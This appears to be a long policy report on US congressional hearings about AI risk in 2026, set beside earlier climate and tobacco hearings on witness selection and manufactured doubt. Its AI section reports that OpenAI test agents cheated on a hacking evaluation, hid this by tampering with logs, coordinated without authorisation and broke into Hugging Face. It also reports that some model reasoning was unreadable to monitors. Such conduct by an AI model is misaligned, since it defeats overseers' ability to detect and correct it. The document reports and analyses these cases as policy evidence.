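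The Frontier Act is also mostly a disclosure law, like California's SB 53, but its preemption clause would block state laws on AI development for three years. That is a short interruption if transformative AI is decades away, but it could cover the period when state rules would matter most if AI research becomes fully automated by 2028. Some safety advocates and Democrats opposed the clause, while Trahan said her bill should "just be the start".

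Lawmakers can support a kill switch without agreeing on when transformative AI will arrive, but the proposal assumes that somebody would notice the problem in time and that the model would not already have copied itself elsewhere or interfered with the controls. Moran, who had asked in 2025 how America could harness automated AI research, co-sponsored the bill while writing that "we need AI to flourish". These positions are compatible because an off switch would hardly hinder AI development unless someone had to use it.

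### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley chaired the main Senate hearing that followed, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", in a subcommittee that normally deals with disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own. The five witnesses were Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project; Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for deception; Chris Painter of the evaluator METR; Paul Ohm, a law professor; and Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos. Hawley also invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

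Kokotajlo told the senators that AI already writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they were starting to train AI to do the rest of the research. In his published spoken testimony, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave "about 50% chance by end of 2028" that they would succeed. This was one of the more usable forecasts Congress had heard from a witness, because it specified an event, a date and a probability. By November he told Patel that full automation in 2027 was slightly more likely than not, so the figure he gave the Senate seems to have gone out of date within two months.

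Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hobbhahn said leading laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years. By saying "could", he left the probability open, as William Saunders had in his 2024 testimony. His date is close to Kokotajlo's, but that does not show that the two experts agreed, though a senator could easily have concluded that they did. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) gave some of the evidence behind his concern. When researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude also led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The first figure comes from one kind of task and the second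 from the company itself, so neither shows when the whole process will be automatic, but a sceptic would have to explain why such a steep trend should stop.

No sceptic was present in 2026, whereas in 2023 the senators had at least heard Gary Marcus say that AGI was not close. Hawley could have invited someone who shares the views of Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, and asked that person and Kokotajlo what evidence would change their minds. Neither Liu nor Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that any senator asked Kokotajlo or Hobbhahn to defend a date.

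### What Painter had observed

In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had actually observed. His main example was the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models.

OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, which TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* describes as unauthorised. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

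The incident is strong evidence that agents can pursue goals nobody gave them, cooperate on a large scale and hide what they are doing. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to do well on a test and, according to OpenAI, were running with reduced safeguards. It also does not show how soon AI research will be automated. Pessimists had long predicted that capable systems would deceive the people supervising them, and the incident makes that part of their argument harder to dismiss.

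Kokotajlo told the senators that there had been several such incidents and that OpenAI had let METR examine only one, for six days on its premises. He compared this to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public. If so, senators would be judging the danger from the cases that companies or their victims chose to disclose.

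Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before people could no longer reliably follow what AI systems were communicating. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in something that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said nobody had a reliable technical way to monitor such a system. Gallego had asked for a forecast, but the answer described something that had already happened, which he could not have learned by debating experts' credentials.

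### Liability and China

Hawley said that an AI agent is a product, so a company that recklessly makes one should be responsible if it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said. Ohm told the senators that existing state and federal laws might cover some cases, but that criminal hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for humans. He urged Congress to consider strict liability for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which would make companies pay without proof that they were careless.

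Liability appeals to legislators who cannot judge a forecast, because a court can wait to rule until harm has occurred. A company that expects its agents to cause no harm should expect to pay little, and one that knows of a danger has a reason to fix it. This works when an agent damages a hospital, but not when a catastrophe is too large for the company ever to pay for or leaves nobody to sue. Kokotajlo's scenario also begins inside a company, where AI systems would train their successors with little supervision before anyone outside had been harmed.

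He had recommended the more direct step of cutting the share of computing power that AI companies use for AI research and development. OpenAI and Anthropic were estimated to use around half of theirs this way. Reducing that to, for example, 10% would slow the race to automate research and leave more for customers and safety work. A senator who accepted his 50% forecast could reasonably support this, but one who shared Erdil's view would see it as a large sacrifice now to prevent something that was probably more than a decade away.

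The debate over stricter safeguards turned to China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," which is itself a forecast about what another government would do. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt caught "between a rock and a hard place". Scott said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life.

Gallego challenged it, asking why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its tightly controlled economy. His question was good but does not entirely answer Ernst, because China could tightly control the agents its citizens use and still push its laboratories to build stronger ones as fast as possible. A witness who studied Chinese AI policy might have helped, but the panel did not have one.

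Some of the most practical testimony did not depend on a forecast. Gaudette told the senators how someone had used AI to attack a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system pointed the attacker to the network that runs the equipment, then quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Many small American utilities, he said, lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly. Congress could fund better monitoring whether AI research becomes automatic in 2028 or 2040.

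### Did the incident matter more than the forecasts?

Members had begun reacting to the Hugging Face attack seven weeks before Coxon resigned. On 22 July the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) quoted Casar calling for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the attack at a hearing when she called for federal testing of advanced models, according to the committee. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, lawmakers were promoting the Kill Switch Act, and six House members from both parties had proposed independent security audits, according to a news report on Rep. Lieu's website. Staff are unlikely to have written these bills in a few days, so the attack probably gave members an occasion to promote ideas they already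 had.

By 11 August, 51 House Democrats had signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their agents had escaped from test environments, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). They also asked for hearings. So before anyone in Congress had heard of Coxon, the attack had already led to specific requests, mostly for testing, audits and information.

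His warning produced more public reaction and bolder proposals. Within three days, dozens of members had responded, as had the president and the Speaker, and bills that had been getting little attention were revived. Casar, the most useful example, asked for testing and disclosure in July, after the attack. In September, after the insiders' forecasts, he was preparing to help Sanders pause advanced AI. The attack alone had not led him to back a pause, but other incidents had come to light in between, so the forecasts may not be the only reason he went further.

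In a letter pressing for a vote on their testing bill, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that hacking by swarms of agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. Both were already concerned enough in 2023 to propose licences for AI developers, so they presumably chose this argument because they expected it to persuade colleagues. A break-in is harder to dismiss as a hoax than a warning is. Tech Policy Press made the same case for oversight, arguing that lawmakers no longer had to ask whether models might eventually have such capabilities.

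Many colleagues were unmoved by either the attack or the forecasts, and neither produced the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate. At the hearing on the attack, Scott kept returning to China. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," said Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on the eve of the recess. By then Congress had already had two such moments, in July and September. The incident seems to have done more to persuade members that a problem existed and to suggest a modest remedy. The forecasts did more to make AI an urgent issue and to bring drastic measures into the discussion.

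The day before the hearing, Trump and Johnson met AI executives at the White House, where the executives signed what Trump called a "morally binding" commitment to safety values. Kim said there was a growing understanding that voluntary commitments were not enough, and that someone had to make sure they were not "empty declarations".

### Amodei's plan

In November, after the elections, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) described what a binding law might contain: mandatory risk assessments for the leading laboratories, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies. The government would be able to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

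The waiting period is the most interesting part for a legislature that cannot agree on a timeline. If much stronger models arrive years apart, a delay of two or three months would matter relatively little to a company. If automated research produces one every few months, the same delay would slow development considerably and give evaluators time to examine each model before the company uses it to build the next. Erdil and Kokotajlo could both support the waiting period while expecting different effects. The law would still have to define "much stronger," and companies would have a strong incentive to argue that their newest model did not qualify.

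David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry that shapes regulation to its own advantage, and Cruz and Scott had made the same charge in September. Parts of the plan could well favour Anthropic, because a large company can spread the cost of assessments and audits over far more revenue than a small one can. But the power to block training would apply first to companies building the most powerful models, including Anthropic.

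It also matters who else wants the same rules. Hobbhahn, who does not run a large AI developer, had asked the Senate for independent evaluations throughout a model's development. But he runs a company that evaluates AI models, so he has an interest too. A legislator who rejects every proposal that would benefit its author will have few left to consider, and would do better to ask what effects each rule would have.

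Kokotajlo had already suggested to the senators a way to test the accusation that the talk of pacing was a cover for capture. If the companies really slowed down, he said, the trend towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI would bend downwards, and everyone could see that the accusation was false. The test is fair, but only the companies hold the information it requires, so Congress would first have to make them disclose it, as he also recommended.

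California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The state can pursue the case without convincing a judge that any forecast is right. Any bill in Congress that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

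## Climate hearings and the choice of witnesses

Josh Hawley called no sceptical witness to his September 2026 hearing on AI agents. Political scientists have studied lawmakers' power to choose witnesses for decades. Much of their work concerns climate change, on which scientists came to agree while members of Congress did not. Two studies of the climate witnesses seem to contradict each other. One suggests that Congress heard roughly what climate scientists believed, and the other that it heard from dissenters far more often than their numbers justified.

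### What the scientists told Congress

Liu, Vedlitz and colleagues (2015), in *Scientists’ views and positions on global warming and climate change*, tested whether some members of Congress called global warming a hoax, or the science unsettled, because they had heard scientists contradict each other. The researchers collected 1,350 testimonies from 253 hearings between 1969 and 2007, and two trained assistants recorded what each witness said about warming, its causes and what the government should do.

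Scientists gave 752 of the testimonies. In 446 of these they stated a view on whether warming was happening. They said it was in 86%, were unsure in 12% and said it was not in 2%. In 281 testimonies they stated a view on the cause. They said human activity was at least partly responsible in 78%, were unsure in 19% and said it was not in 3%. University scientists, government scientists and those who worked for companies or interest groups gave similar answers. Liu and colleagues concluded that divided testimony could not explain the divisions in Congress.

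Party control made some difference. When Democrats controlled both chambers, scientists said warming was happening in 89% of the testimonies in which they gave a view, compared with 77% when Republicans controlled both. Outright denials made up 1% under Democrats and 6.5% under Republicans, though the second figure represents only six testimonies.

These percentages leave out the 63% of scientists' testimonies that did not say whether people were causing the warming. The scientists may have thought it too obvious to mention, or the committee may have asked them about something else. Either way, a member could have sat through most of this testimony without hearing the field's main conclusion.

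### Over a quarter of expert testimonies

Researchers classified every witness at congressional climate hearings from 1997 to 2016 by credentials and beliefs. Some were credentialed contrarians, qualified experts who reject conclusions widely accepted in their own field. These contrarians made up less than 1% of climate experts but gave over a quarter of the expert testimonies in Congress. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to call credentialed experts, largely because they called so many contrarians. Counting credentials alone could therefore give the misleading impression that Republicans were more interested in expertise.

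Both results can be true, partly because the two studies overlap by only 11 years. Liu and colleagues included the 1970s and 1980s, before climate science became so partisan, and stopped in 2007. The later study covers the fight over a bill to cap carbon emissions, which failed in 2010, and six years of a Republican House after that.

The coding matters more, because Liu and colleagues asked whether a witness accepted that people caused warming "at least to some degree", and many contrarians do. *House Science Hearing Showcases Partisan Climate Debate* (2011), a report from the American Institute of Physics, describes testimony that year by John Christy of the University of Alabama, a prominent critic of mainstream climate science. Asked by the House Science Committee whether greenhouse gases were partly to blame for rising temperatures, Christy said they had a warming influence but that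 nobody could be certain temperatures would keep rising. That would probably count as a "yes" on the cause under Liu's rules, although a coder who looked at Christy's wider record would probably call him a contrarian.

Suppose experts give 40 testimonies, ten of them by contrarians, and all state a view on the cause of global warming. If eight contrarians concede that people cause some of the warming, Liu's method records 38 "yes" answers and two "no" answers, or 95% agreement, even though contrarians gave a quarter of the testimonies.

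The two studies also use different denominators. Liu and colleagues counted as a scientist any professor, researcher or analyst from a research organisation, with or without climate expertise, and calculated their percentages only from testimonies that stated a view. Both studies count testimonies rather than people, so a few frequent witnesses can have a large effect on the percentages. In 2017 Eddie Bernice Johnson, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said the three witnesses the Republicans had called that day had together appeared before Congress at least 20 times in the previous decade.

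The gap between the studies also narrows if one adds Liu's "unsure" and "no" answers on the cause, which together make up 22%. This group is not the same as the contrarians, because doubt was respectable for much of the period. Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT who defended the mainstream view at the 2011 hearing, said he had not found the evidence conclusive in the 1980s. Still, 22% is a lot of doubt if Congress heard "near-complete scientific agreement", as Liu and colleagues say.

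### How four witnesses can misrepresent a field

On 29 March 2017 the House Science Committee questioned four academics about climate science. The Republican majority had invited Christy, Judith Curry and Roger Pielke Jr., and the Democrats had invited Michael Mann (Thomas, 2017, *House Science Committee Chairman Questions Credibility of Climate Science*). Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, pointed out that 97% of the papers that took a position on the cause of global warming recognised a human influence. "For a balanced panel, we'd need 96 more Dr. Manns," she said (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2017, *Climate Science*, transcript).

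Her arithmetic works if 97% of papers means 97% of scientists and all three Republican witnesses were dissenters. A panel of four can show dissent only in steps of 25 percentage points, so it cannot represent 3% at all. If the committee had picked four scientists by lottery from a field with 3% dissenters, the chances would have been:

| Dissenters on the panel | Apparent share of dissent | Chance in a random draw |
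|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89% |
| One | 25% | 11% |
| Two | 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| Three | 75% | About 1 in 9,500 |

One dissenter among four witnesses makes dissent look about eight times as common as it is if 3% of the field dissents, and 25 times as common if 1% does. A chair who gave contrarians one seat in four at every hearing would produce almost as much overrepresentation as the researchers found for 1997 to 2016, even though that share may seem modest to the chair.

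A hearing or news report creates false balance when it treats two positions as roughly equal although the evidence strongly favours one. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance* describes the same problem at a British public inquiry into a proposed coal mine, where the company relied on consultants it had commissioned and many of its opponents were climate specialists.

Mann complained in 2017 that he was the only witness "in the mainstream" (Mother Jones, *A Scientist Just Spent 2 Hours Debating the Biggest Global Warming Deniers*, 2017). Curry, who agreed with him on little else, also thought such panels were misleading. Curry (2019) wrote that putting the two of them in one hearing gave members "dueling" perspectives but hardly showed the range or distribution of scientists' views. She added that a hearing, unlike a court case, leaves too little time to probe the differences.

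The three Republican witnesses also held different positions. Pielke said his work on extreme weather was consistent with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that assesses climate research. Bonamici noted that Pielke might support a carbon tax. A member who judged Pielke by the party that invited him would have misunderstood his views. In *Mr. Pielke Goes to Washington*, Pielke recalls a Senate hearing at which a Democrat asked him whether climate change was real, a point on which they agreed, and avoided the subject of his testimony, extreme events.

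Lamar Smith, the committee's Republican chair, objected that the 97% figure came from "a small sample of a small sample" and reflected only whether humans had contributed any part of the change. His second point, about how much a consensus covers, is reasonable and applies equally to Liu's 78%. But Johnson had already cited a stronger conclusion. The IPCC, which uses fixed phrases for degrees of certainty, considered it "extremely likely" that human influence was the dominant cause of the warming.

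Two years later, climate scientists had not changed their minds, but Democrats controlled the House and could choose most of the witnesses. AIP reported that disagreements at the Democrats' first climate hearing in the same committee were comparatively mild.

### Whom committees invite

Climate is an extreme case, but committees choose witnesses strategically on other subjects too. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You assembled data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. About a quarter of the witnesses were federal agency officials, and only 8% came from universities and think tanks. The study examines when committees seek analytical information, which Ban, Park and You define in their book as falsifiable statements about the policies under consideration. Officials and researchers supply the most of this information, and individual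 citizens and religious groups supply less.

Committees call more of these analytical witnesses when a hearing has no bill attached, because the chair has not yet taken a public position and is free to learn. Once there is a bill, committees turn more to trade unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose testimony shows who supports the bill and helps persuade others to back it. When the president's party also controls Congress, committees invite more agency officials. Under divided government, they replace some of those officials with outside researchers.

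Ban and colleagues also studied what happened after 1995, when a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given Congress technical advice. The committees that had relied most on research from within Congress then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses. A committee apparently needs some expertise of its own to find and use outside experts.

In *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You report that testimony contains less analytical information when a committee is more polarised. They also mention the Senate's September 2023 AI hearings, where Richard Blumenthal told the witnesses that he could "tie the proposals to specific comments" by Sam Altman and others. They present this as evidence that testimony helps lawmakers write laws. But Blumenthal and Hawley had already published their framework, so the remark could also mean that they were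 using testimony to attach experts' names to it.

This research suggests that a legislature should hear rival AI forecasters before a chair commits to a bill. By his 2026 hearing, Hawley already had a testing bill and had announced a liability bill the day before. His panel would still probably score well as a source of analytical information, because it was full of researchers who made specific, falsifiable claims. Christy might score well too, since he brought the committee a comparison of climate models with temperature measurements in 2017. Ban and colleagues measure what kind of information a committee receives, so a committee could score well even if all its analysis came from one side.

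*A Discourse Analysis Framework for Legislative and Social Media Debates* (2024) compares the arguments of members and witnesses at hearings on subjects such as abortion. Members who could choose witnesses tended to pick people who argued as they did, and Republicans seemed to do this more strategically than Democrats. On climate, Democratic Congresses invited more environmental scientists to describe the threat, while Republican Congresses invited more industrial scientists to look for solutions.

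Industry's share of witnesses at the House Science Committee rose from 18% to 28% over five Congresses, under both parties, according to the Roll Call commentary *When We Sideline Science, Our Democracy Suffers* (2014). Academics' share fell from 33% to under 25% in the last two of those Congresses. Money may also have helped contrarians get invited. At hearings on climate science and carbon trading from 2003 to 2010, their presence rose with the fossil fuel industry's lobbying and campaign contributions, but this correlation could also arise if companies gave more to politicians who already wanted such witnesses.

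Members of Congress may not listen to the experts they invite. In *Scientists in Congress*, a paper for a 2026 conference, Ban, Park and You examined how members questioned witnesses from universities and think tanks between 1997 and 2018. Members of both parties grandstanded more with these witnesses, especially on polarised issues. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the witnesses' analysis.

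### Why the hearings did not advance policy

In *Intractable Debate*, Meyer (2006) argued that climate hearings had impeded policy. He compared hearings from 1991, 1995 and 2005. The science had advanced considerably over those 14 years, but many of the same disagreements and misunderstandings kept recurring.

In 1991 three scientists disagreed about how serious climate change would be. Jerry Mahlman, who ran a government climate laboratory, gave probabilities for a series of predictions about the next 50 years. Richard Lindzen of MIT expected better theory and models to show that the problem was small, and Ralph Cicerone of the University of California took a position between them. But all three agreed that policymakers could not use existing climate models to decide what to do, and that they would have useful information within about ten years. Don Ritter, a Republican from Pennsylvania,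 did not want to "put the policy cart before the science horse".

George Brown, a California Democrat, objected that scientific uncertainty had become "an operational synonym for inaction". But he sent a written statement instead of attending, so nobody at the hearing challenged the assumption that policy should wait for science.

At the 1995 hearing Robert Watson, representing the IPCC, said that governments would have to choose policies despite considerable uncertainty. Patrick Michaels of the University of Virginia accused the climate establishment of suppressing a minority of scientists. He said climate models were inaccurate, but also that their latest results had moved closer to his own. He did not explain why agreement with his results should make the models more trustworthy. Mahlman gave nearly the same testimony as before and left members to "place their bets".

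By 2005 the argument was about what counts as good science. One witness was Michael Crichton, a novelist who had written a thriller about an environmental conspiracy. He and the meteorologist William Gray said good science must be verifiable and repeatable, a standard that would rule out climate models as a guide to policy. Their opponents, including Senator Hillary Clinton, said peer review should decide what counts.

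Meyer gives three reasons why such hearings fail. First, everyone pretends that the experts are objective, which hides the interests and values of both lawmakers and witnesses. Second, the few witnesses represent a narrow range of disciplines and of ideas about what makes science relevant. Third, when experts conflict, lawmakers cannot easily separate accepted science from a witness's personal judgement or political opinion.

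His first reason explains how disagreement among experts can lead to delay, which a study of witness selection alone would miss. If members believe that science will produce a single objective answer, they see any disagreement as a sign that one side is distorting the facts or that the answer isn't ready, and either way they can postpone a decision. Mahlman found this strange. In 1991 he told the members that, judging by the newspapers, they made decisions every day with "equivalent or greater uncertainties".

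Meyer's evidence is thin, however. He says he chose his three hearings "somewhat haphazardly", and he did not trace their effect on any bill. The hearings had different purposes and were held by different committees, which makes their similarities striking, but he does not compare them with hearings that went well on another subject. He also accepts that hearings can build a public record and increase support for a policy that somebody already favours.

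### Would more information have settled it?

Members on both sides often said that they needed better science. If so, disagreement should have shrunk as the evidence improved, and it did among scientists. Emanuel changed his mind over two decades of new research. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who had long doubted the temperature records, checked them and told the 2011 hearing that they were good enough to show climate change. His answer may have disappointed the committee's chair, Ralph Hall, who said he had invited the witnesses because they had raised questions about climate science.

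The evidence had less effect on members of Congress. *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech* examines floor speeches from 1994 to 2024, a period in which the evidence for human-caused warming grew much stronger. By far the most common contrarian argument, making up over a third of the total, was that climate policy costs too much. More temperature measurements could not rebut that argument. Its claims about jobs and energy prices can be tested, but economists would have to supply the evidence.

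The parties may also have been reading different research, and more research gives each side more papers to choose from. Over 25 years, congressional committees and think tanks on the two sides cited very few of the same scientific papers, according to *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science* from The Journalist's Resource.

Liu and colleagues took their results as evidence against the information theory, since members disagreed even though most scientists told them much the same thing. That conclusion goes a little too far, because they combined testimony from more than 20 committees over 39 years, and no member heard more than a fraction of it. A Republican who joined the House Science Committee in 2011 could have gotten a quite different impression from the hearings he attended. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to give politicians different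 information and then measure their beliefs, as some have done in experiments.

Information probably changed which claims members were willing to dispute. By 2017 Smith was saying, "I believe the climate is changing and that humans play a role," and questioned only how large that role was. Seventeen House Republicans had introduced legislation committing to address climate change. But Smith also wanted the debate to continue until scientists followed his idea of the scientific method, and Pielke told the same hearing that billions of dollars more in research would produce much the same findings. He said that the risks were real, the future was uncertain, and Congress had choices about how to respond.

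In 2011 Andy Harris, a Maryland Republican, asked Emanuel why he supported action when he admitted that his predictions were uncertain. Emanuel compared action to buying fire insurance, a comparison that a member of the House of Lords later made in a debate on AI. Better climate data alone could not settle whether action was worth the cost.

### Why AI timelines are different

The researchers could count credentialed contrarians because climate science had a consensus for them to reject. Scientists had reviewed thousands of papers, surveyed each other and written joint assessments. Measuring agreement was still not simple. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018) raises the possibility that American experts felt pressure to play down their disagreements because they knew sceptics could exploit them. But the majority who agreed that people were warming the planet was far too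 large for this pressure to change the result.

AI forecasters have no such majority on timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave estimates for AGI that span decades, and Daniel Kokotajlo thinks an intelligence explosion before 2029 is far more likely than Ege Erdil does. Neither man is a contrarian, because the field has no accepted date to reject. Giving them equal time at a hearing would therefore give committee members a fairly accurate picture of expert opinion rather than a false balance, whereas a panel that agreed on a date would mislead them.

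Congress has made this mistake more often with AI. The three main witnesses in July 2023 were all worried about advanced AI, and no sceptic testified in September 2026. This can happen even when the chair is unbiased. If half of all experts expect AGI before a certain year and half after it, four experts chosen at random will all fall on the same side one time in eight. A chair can avoid that by deliberately inviting people from both ends of the range. Curry's complaint about duelling experts still applies, since members who hear only Kokotajlo and Erdil might not realise that many forecasters expect AGI later than either does, so the chair can also ask one witness to explain how common each view is.

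The argument for balanced panels applies only when experts really disagree. They disagree about when AI research will become fully automated, but they have much less reason to disagree about whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A committee that gave half its witness seats to people who denied the break-in would repeat the mistake of the climate hearings.

The closest climate precedent for the dispute over AI timelines is probably the 1991 hearing, when qualified scientists still disagreed about how serious the problem was and a mixed panel was fair. The members accepted a ten-year wait for better information. If a committee made the same choice about AI in 2026, the information would arrive in 2036. That might be soon enough if Erdil is right, but it would be far too late if Kokotajlo is.

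## Tobacco hearings and paid scientific doubt

Contrarians at climate hearings owed their extra seats largely to committee chairs, but at tobacco hearings the industry had helped to create the dissent. In the 1960s cigarette companies paid for research and testimony that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and members of Congress had few ways to tell this from ordinary scientific doubt. Leaks and lawsuits later made the companies' files public, so historians can compare what Congress heard with what the companies knew. California's AI working group cited this history when it argued for disclosure.

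### Who found the witnesses

In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. It had reviewed about 7,000 articles and found that average smokers had nine to ten times a non-smoker's risk of the disease. The historian Brandt says in *Written Direct* that no substantial study in the 1950s had contradicted the link. He was testifying for the government in its lawsuit against tobacco companies, but much of his evidence comes from the companies' own documents.

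That June the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, ordered companies to warn on packs and in advertisements that smoking could cause death from cancer and other diseases. Okamoto writes in *The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965* that the industry wanted Congress to take over the issue because members from tobacco states held many of the senior posts there. The FTC agreed to wait. The Senate Commerce Committee held eight days of hearings from 22 March 1965, and a House committee then held eight more.

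In *Senator Ervin Address Before US Senate*, Sam Ervin of North Carolina, a tobacco state, explained how he had judged the testimony. He said he had no medical knowledge but had long experience of weighing scientific evidence as a lawyer and judge. He sided with Alvis Green, a chest specialist who had studied lung cancer for 50 years and told the Commerce Committee that there was "no proof of causal relationship". Ervin also cited an encyclopedia as saying that the basic cause of cancer was unknown. That was true, but doctors could know that smoking caused tumours without knowing how a tumour starts.

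Green may have been entirely sincere, but Ervin relied on credentials, and the industry's lawyers sought witnesses who had them. In 1964, two British tobacco researchers toured the American companies and described an "extremely powerful" committee of company lawyers that set policy on research and publicity and was particularly concerned with possible legislation. Their report stayed secret for 32 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Paper Details U.S. Anti-Smoking Defense*. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* reports that the judge in the government's lawsuit later found that industry lawyers had identified "friendly" scientific witnesses.

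Darrell Huff, who wrote the popular book *How to Lie with Statistics*, was not a scientist, but he testified on the first day of the Senate hearings and accused the Surgeon General's committee of "fallacies". The historian Robert Proctor, quoted in Chance's *Statistics for Cigarette Sellers*, says Huff was paid to ridicule the link between cigarettes and disease.

Members of Congress could have known about some of the industry's research funding. In January 1954 the companies announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 448 newspapers, and the committee later sent members a booklet summarising more than 30 papers that suited the industry. Anyone could discount research that openly carried the committee's name, but the lawyers' role in the funding was much harder to see. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that James Glenn, who chaired the committee's successor, admitted to a House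 subcommittee only in May 1994 that the organisation had bypassed its scientific advisers to award "special project" grants that lawyers had requested. According to Brandt, some of that money went to research connected with preparing witnesses.

### A caution on the side of the pack

President Lyndon Johnson signed the resulting law on 27 July 1965. It required every pack to carry the sentence "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health", which mentioned neither cancer nor death. The law also barred the FTC, states and cities from requiring any other label on packs, or any health warning in advertisements, until at least July 1969. The New York Times called it "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation", according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy.

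The claim of scientific uncertainty probably helped tobacco companies most in influencing the wording of any warning. Bowman Gray, the chairman of R. J. Reynolds, told the Senate committee that any caution should reflect "the lack of definitive clinical and laboratory scientific evidence", according to a quotation collected by the Cry Wolf Project. Six years earlier, a chemist at his company had reported eight substances in cigarette smoke that caused skin cancer in mice.

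The industry had other arguments besides doubt, and perhaps better ones. At the FTC's hearing in March 1964, the companies' defenders talked about economics rather than dispute the Surgeon General's report, according to Time's *Tobacco*. The companies had also hired Earle Clements, a former senator and an old colleague of Johnson's, as their lobbyist. Okamoto argues that the industry had come to see some kind of label as inevitable, so it accepted a vague one on packs to keep warnings out of advertisements, where children and other future smokers would see them.

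### Seven executives under oath

On 14 April 1994 Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee on health, questioned the heads of seven tobacco companies under oath. All seven said they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* shows that the argument depended heavily on the definition of addiction. William Campbell of Philip Morris compared nicotine with the caffeine in coffee, said nobody was likely to be arrested for driving under the influence of cigarettes, and noted that 40 million Americans had given up smoking, 90% of them without outside help.

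Two weeks earlier, Waxman had released a 1983 study by a Philip Morris scientist that he said the company had suppressed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nicotine Study Suppressed, Waxman Says* (1994). Campbell replied that the scientist had published related work. He conceded that the study had found some evidence that rats would give themselves nicotine, but said it had found no physical dependence. Few members could have judged that answer, but they could ask to see the rest of the research, and the executives reluctantly agreed to hand over animal studies, notes and internal memos. When James Johnston of R. J. Reynolds refused to supply anything he considered a trade secret, he was threatened with a subpoena, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

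Newspapers soon began to publish leaked documents, and many more came out in court. Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, had written in July 1963 that the industry would like to prove that nothing in smoke caused cancer, but that the odds were "greatly against success". In the same memo he called nicotine addictive. In 1972 a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described its strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". A 1979 Philip Morris memo on possible research listed "subjects to be avoided", including any attempt to relate human disease to smoking.

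These documents did not change Congress at once. In 1995, after Republicans took control of the House, Waxman complained in the Congressional Record that Philip Morris had refused him almost all the documents he wanted and that Congress seemed to have stopped investigating. The Justice Department looked into whether the seven executives had lied but never charged any of them with perjury. Each had testified only about what he believed, which is hard to disprove.

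By 1997, though, even a Republican committee chairman, Senator Orrin Hatch, wanted to call the executives in "to admit that they now know that nicotine is addictive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*. The heads of five companies were due to testify again in January 1998, and this time members could question them about internal documents and admissions by a rival company, Liggett (the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* (1998)). A legal settlement that year dissolved the industry's research council. The sworn testimony of 1994 had mattered mainly because it put the companies' position on the public record, where anyone could compare it with the documents.

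### Smoking at work

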